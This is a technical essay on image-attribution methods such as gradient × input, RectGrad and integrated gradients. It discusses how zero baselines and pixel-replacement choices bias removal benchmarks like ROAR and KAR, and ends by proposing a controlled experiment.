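Climate researchers Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) encountered the zero problem in a benchmark where the correct answers were all known. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, they generated 65-by-65-pixel images containing circular and square frames, with frame pixels set to 1 and all others to 0. They trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images to tell whether the squares or the circles covered more pixels, and it was right on slightly more than 99% of the test images.

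The task determines each pixel's contribution. For the class "squares", a pixel in a square frame contributes 1, a pixel in a circular frame −1, and a background pixel 0. An image with 270 square pixels and 180 circle pixels has a total of 90, so the correct class is "squares". In the images that Mamalakis and colleagues examined, the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients correlated with these known contributions at about 0.5 to 0.6. A version of LRP that combines two rules did best, at 0.8 to 0.9.

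They then repeated the shift that Kindermans and colleagues had tried on MNIST, subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the first-layer constants to match. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, and most LRP rules gave the body of every frame a score of zero, and most of these methods highlighted only the perimeter. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and an LRP variant that ignores pixel values in the lowest layers produced much the same maps as before. A new network trained on the shifted images produced very similar results, so the adjusted constants did not cause the change.

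Mamalakis and colleagues call such methods "ignorant to zero input". They did not test RectGrad, but its final multiplication would also give the frames zero attribution.

The answer key also has a baseline, a blank image, which represents the absence of any frame. Before the shift, this image was all zeros, so methods that multiply by the input automatically got every background pixel right, an advantage that Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge. After the shift, they changed the key's baseline to −1, while the hidden baseline of gradient × input stayed at 0. The benchmark therefore shows the effect of a mismatch between a method's baseline and the one the user has in mind.

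In another of their examples, a network computes the sum of cos(xᵢ) and every input is 0. Each input contributes cos(0) = 1 to the output, but gradient × input assigns each one zero. Removing the multiplication by the input would not help, because the derivative of cosine is also zero at 0.

In climate data, the meaning of zero can depend on the units. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) compares baselines for a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. For the year 2022 in one climate simulation, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. With a baseline of 0 °C everywhere, integrated gradients attributed the estimate mainly to the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, it highlighted the Himalayas, eastern Asia and other regions that distinguish 2022 from the earlier climate.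 Gradient × input has no adjustable baseline. It gives a region at exactly 0 °C a score of zero, but could give the same region a large score if the temperatures were in kelvin.

The review *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that zero is more meaningful when the inputs are standardised anomalies, meaning departures from the long-term average. Gradient × input then compares each region with its normal climate. But a region with average weather still gets no attribution, even though a forecast may depend on the weather there being average.

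### Does the gradient itself mark the right features?

No Bias RectGrad displays a gradient, so the correction can only work if gradients mark what a model uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the plain gradient does this, using a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in either block.

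The networks, a ResNet18 and a fully connected network, reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting the whole pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the plain gradient highlighted both the digit block and the pattern block.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where the digit could have been, as well as where it is. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. The gradient then highlighted the digit and little of the pattern.

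They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified case. In one version of it, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The last five never carry any information. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a solution that separates the classes by the largest possible margin and whose gradient has the same size at all of the first five positions. If the third number is the 1, the gradient for the predicted class is

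(g, g, g, g, g, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The gradient correctly leaves out the five useless positions but can't single out the one that decided this prediction. Multiplying by the input gives

(0, 0, g, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

which does single it out. In this dataset a zero really means that nothing is there, so the multiplication helps. It can't rescue the BlockMNIST maps in the same way, because the uninformative block contains lines of its own. Integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers parts of the image) all highlighted that block too.

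Whether leakage is an error depends on the question being asked. Drawing a digit in the other block would probably change the score, so the gradient there may correctly describe the network's sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a reader will take the highlighted pattern for a reason behind the prediction.

These experiments did not include RectGrad, but No Bias RectGrad with a threshold of zero is the same as Guided Backpropagation, which leaked. A higher threshold might suppress the leakage, but nobody seems to have checked. Leakage also depends on the network. After adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

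### Removing pixels and retraining

Ordinary photographs have no planted features to check an attribution against, so removal tests use the model's behaviour instead. The experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, a few per cent at a time, and records how quickly the class score or accuracy falls. A faster fall suggests a better ranking. The test can also start with the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case a better ranking should keep the score or accuracy high for longer.

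The altered images look like nothing the network saw in training, so it may fail because they are strange rather than because they lack information. Kim and colleagues therefore used two procedures proposed by Hooker and colleagues. Remove and retrain (ROAR) replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the whole dataset and trains a new network on the result. Keep and retrain (KAR) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead. Kim and colleagues replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in the CIFAR-10 images with a constant value and trained three networks at each level. They scored ROAR by the area under the accuracy curve and KAR by the area above it, so lower is better for both:

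| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The two figures for the random ranking add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the areas are average accuracies. If so, networks averaged 53.9% accuracy after losing the pixels that RectGrad ranked highest, compared with 54.1% for gradient × input and 55.6% for a random ranking. RectGrad's lead over gradient × input is 0.23 percentage points. If accuracy varied by half a point from one training run to the next, chance could easily produce a gap this large between two averages of 15 networks.

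The KAR result is much clearer. Networks averaged 66.2% accuracy when RectGrad determined which pixels to discard, compared with 58.2% for gradient × input and 55.6% for random selection. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence that RectGrad is good at identifying irrelevant features.

The plain gradient did no better than chance on either test, and multiplying it by the input improved both results. This seems to count against Brocki and Chung's correction for input bias, though the table has no row for RectGrad without the multiplication. The nearest substitute is Guided Backpropagation, which differs from RectGrad in both the threshold and the multiplication, so we can't tell from the table which difference made RectGrad better.

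Shah and colleagues confirmed the poor result for the plain gradient with a related measure, DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient, kept only the top k per cent, set the rest to zero and trained a new network. They did the same with the bottom k per cent and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores zero on average. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever they kept less than about 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with small gradients were more useful to the new network than those with large ones.

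The result varied across architectures and datasets. Fully connected networks had positive differences on photographs of house numbers and roughly zero on Fashion MNIST. Adversarial training again had a large effect. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and roughly 15 after adversarial training.

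### The replacement colour is a baseline

A removal test has to replace a pixel with something, and in a linear model this choice determines the answer. If pixel xᵢ has the weight wᵢ, replacing it with a constant c lowers the score by

wᵢxᵢ − wᵢc = wᵢ(xᵢ − c)

This is the attribution that gradient × input or integrated gradients would give the pixel with c as the baseline. So the removal test agrees perfectly with any method that has the same baseline. If both use black, the method gives black pixels a score of zero, and "removing" them in the test has no effect.

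The four-pixel image shows how the two choices interact. For each map, the table gives the pixel with the highest score (or, for the plain gradient, the largest weight regardless of sign) and the drop in the class score when that pixel is replaced:

| Map | Top pixel | Drop if replaced with black | Drop if replaced with mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, black stored as 0 | Mid-grey | 1.5 | 0 |
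| Gradient × input, mid-grey stored as 0 | Black | 0 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | Black | 0 | 2 |

All three rows describe the same model and picture. Gradient × input finds the best pixel when the replacement colour matches the colour stored as zero; otherwise, it finds a pixel that makes no difference. The plain gradient looks useless when the replacement is black and excellent when it is mid-grey.

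Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. They considered the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels without retraining. When removing a pixel means setting it to zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the methods that get the best possible result. When it means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because adding noise ξ changes the score by wᵢξ, which doesn't depend on the pixel's own colour.

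Replacing a pixel with noise is different from adding noise to it. If the new value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average drop is wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), the same as when the pixel is replaced with mid-grey. Individual replacements still affect a grey pixel, but the typical effect (the root mean square) is half as large as for a black pixel with the same weight. Random replacement therefore reduces the test's colour bias but doesn't remove it.

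The match is only approximate for deep networks, because they are not linear, but the choice of replacement still matters. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the deletion test's ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels, gave a more stable ranking. But 80% of its score came from images far from anything the network had been trained on, so its stability is little reason to trust it.

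Sarpong and Commey point out a similar circularity in another common test, which checks maps for completeness. Methods designed to be complete pass it trivially. Passing a test is weak evidence for a method when both rest on the same assumption.

### What retraining changes

The formula wᵢ(xᵢ − c) no longer describes the result after retraining, because ROAR measures how well a new network can classify the images from the remaining information, not how the old network's score changes. The new network can learn to ignore an unusual replacement colour. When Shah and colleagues filled the removed CIFAR-10 pixels with random noise instead of zeros, their DiffROAR results did not change. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent across architectures and datasets.

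Even with retraining, replacing a pixel has no effect if it already has the replacement colour. Suppose a map for the black-box experiment correctly ranks the box pixels highest. If the experimenter replaces them with black, the images with a box don't change, and the new network can separate the two groups as easily as the old one. If the experimenter replaces them with grey, the new network can detect the grey box instead. Either way accuracy stays high, so the correct map appears to have highlighted unimportant pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* describes the problem with grey replacement in general terms, noting that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

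The noise experiment doesn't settle the matter for methods that multiply by the input, because it tested the plain gradient, which doesn't automatically rank any colour last. Gradient × input does, and in Kim and colleagues' study that colour was mid-grey. They don't specify the constant that replaced the removed pixels. If it was also mid-grey, KAR would have replaced many nearly grey pixels with grey, which hardly alters the images. Accuracy would then stay high partly because of the pixels' colours, whatever the network had learned. This advantage would disappear if the constant was black. Some of the lead of RectGrad and gradient × input in the table could therefore come from a shared baseline, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

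When RectGrad gives many pixels a score of zero, the map doesn't determine which of them to remove first. If a program breaks ties by position, it may remove whole rows from one side of the image and leave the object intact. The paper doesn't explain how tied pixels were ordered, although the order could affect KAR considerably.

### The search for a better replacement

Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first can reduce the damage from unnatural images. When *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* applied the usual test to VGG-16 and painted the highest-ranked pixels black, several attribution methods did about as well as random removal. The scattered black pixels created many sharp edges, which disrupted the network's output regardless of which pixels they covered. The paper therefore reversed the order. This partly separates the effect of the edges from the effect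 of losing information, but the removed pixels are still painted black.

Other researchers have looked for more natural ways to fill in removed pixels. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists the main options besides zero and the mean colour: averaging the output over many plausible values, adding noise, and using a generative model to paint in realistic content. According to the paper, these methods are often complex and can introduce their own artefacts. Retraining is effective, but often takes too much compute for large pretrained models.

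Picard and colleagues described choosing a replacement as a trade-off between removing the information the network uses and keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when the replacement covered the entire image. They proposed generating a replacement for each network by optimising an image until the activations in the second-to-last layer are close to zero, which improved the trade-off. With such an image, no single colour always escapes removal, though individual pixels can still match the replacement by chance.

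Current practice is more modest. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains VMamba, a recent type of image model, mainly replaced pixels with the mean colour in its test on 1,000 images. It repeated the test using a heavily blurred copy of each image, because the results depend on the replacement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) replaced pixels with the mean of each colour channel and also ran ROAD, a test that estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds a little noise.

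Repeating a test with a second replacement is clearly better than using one unexplained constant, but these choices still favour some colours. Many networks receive images with the average colour subtracted, so the mean is stored as roughly zero. For these networks, replacing pixels with the mean gives the test nearly the same baseline as gradient × input, one of the methods *What Pixels Are Enough?* compared. Blurring and filling from the surroundings both leave the middle of a large black area black, unless they draw on pixels from outside it.

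### A test that could separate the two versions

A direct comparison of RectGrad and No Bias RectGrad should use the same network, threshold and backpropagated gradient, so that the maps differ only in the final multiplication. Both methods should keep their negative scores and combine the colour channels in the same way. The comparison should also include the plain gradient and gradient × input, to test whether the multiplication has the same effect without the thresholds.

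A test with a planted answer could place a small square inside a fixed frame in every image. In one task, the square is black for one class and white for the other. In a control task, the square is black or white at random, and the class depends on an object elsewhere in the image. The experimenter would first repaint parts of the square and record how the class score changes, to confirm that the network uses the square's interior in the first task and ignores it in the control.

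A good map should give the square a larger share of the attribution in the first task than in the control, whether the square is black or white. With black stored as zero, RectGrad must fail for black squares because it gives them zero attribution in both tasks. The result for No Bias RectGrad is uncertain. If it highlighted black squares only where they matter, that would show that the correction works. If it highlighted them equally in both tasks, the correction would have restored noise along with the signal. It might also fail to highlight them in either task because the thresholds suppress their attribution.

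A removal test could then check the result on ordinary photographs by independently varying the colour stored as zero and the colour that replaces removed pixels. Each could be black or mid-grey. Adjusting the first-layer constants and any padding lets the experimenter change the colour stored as zero without changing the network's predictions. No Bias RectGrad's ranking would be the same under both encodings. If RectGrad did better only when the two colours matched, its advantage would come from that match rather than from a better account of the network.

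The comparison also needs a ranking that uses no network and orders pixels by their distance from the stored zero. If this ranking beats a random one, colour alone can improve a score on the test, and any lead for RectGrad has to be measured against the colour ranking. The ROAR differences in 2019 were so small that three networks per setting would be too few, and the results should include the variation between training runs.
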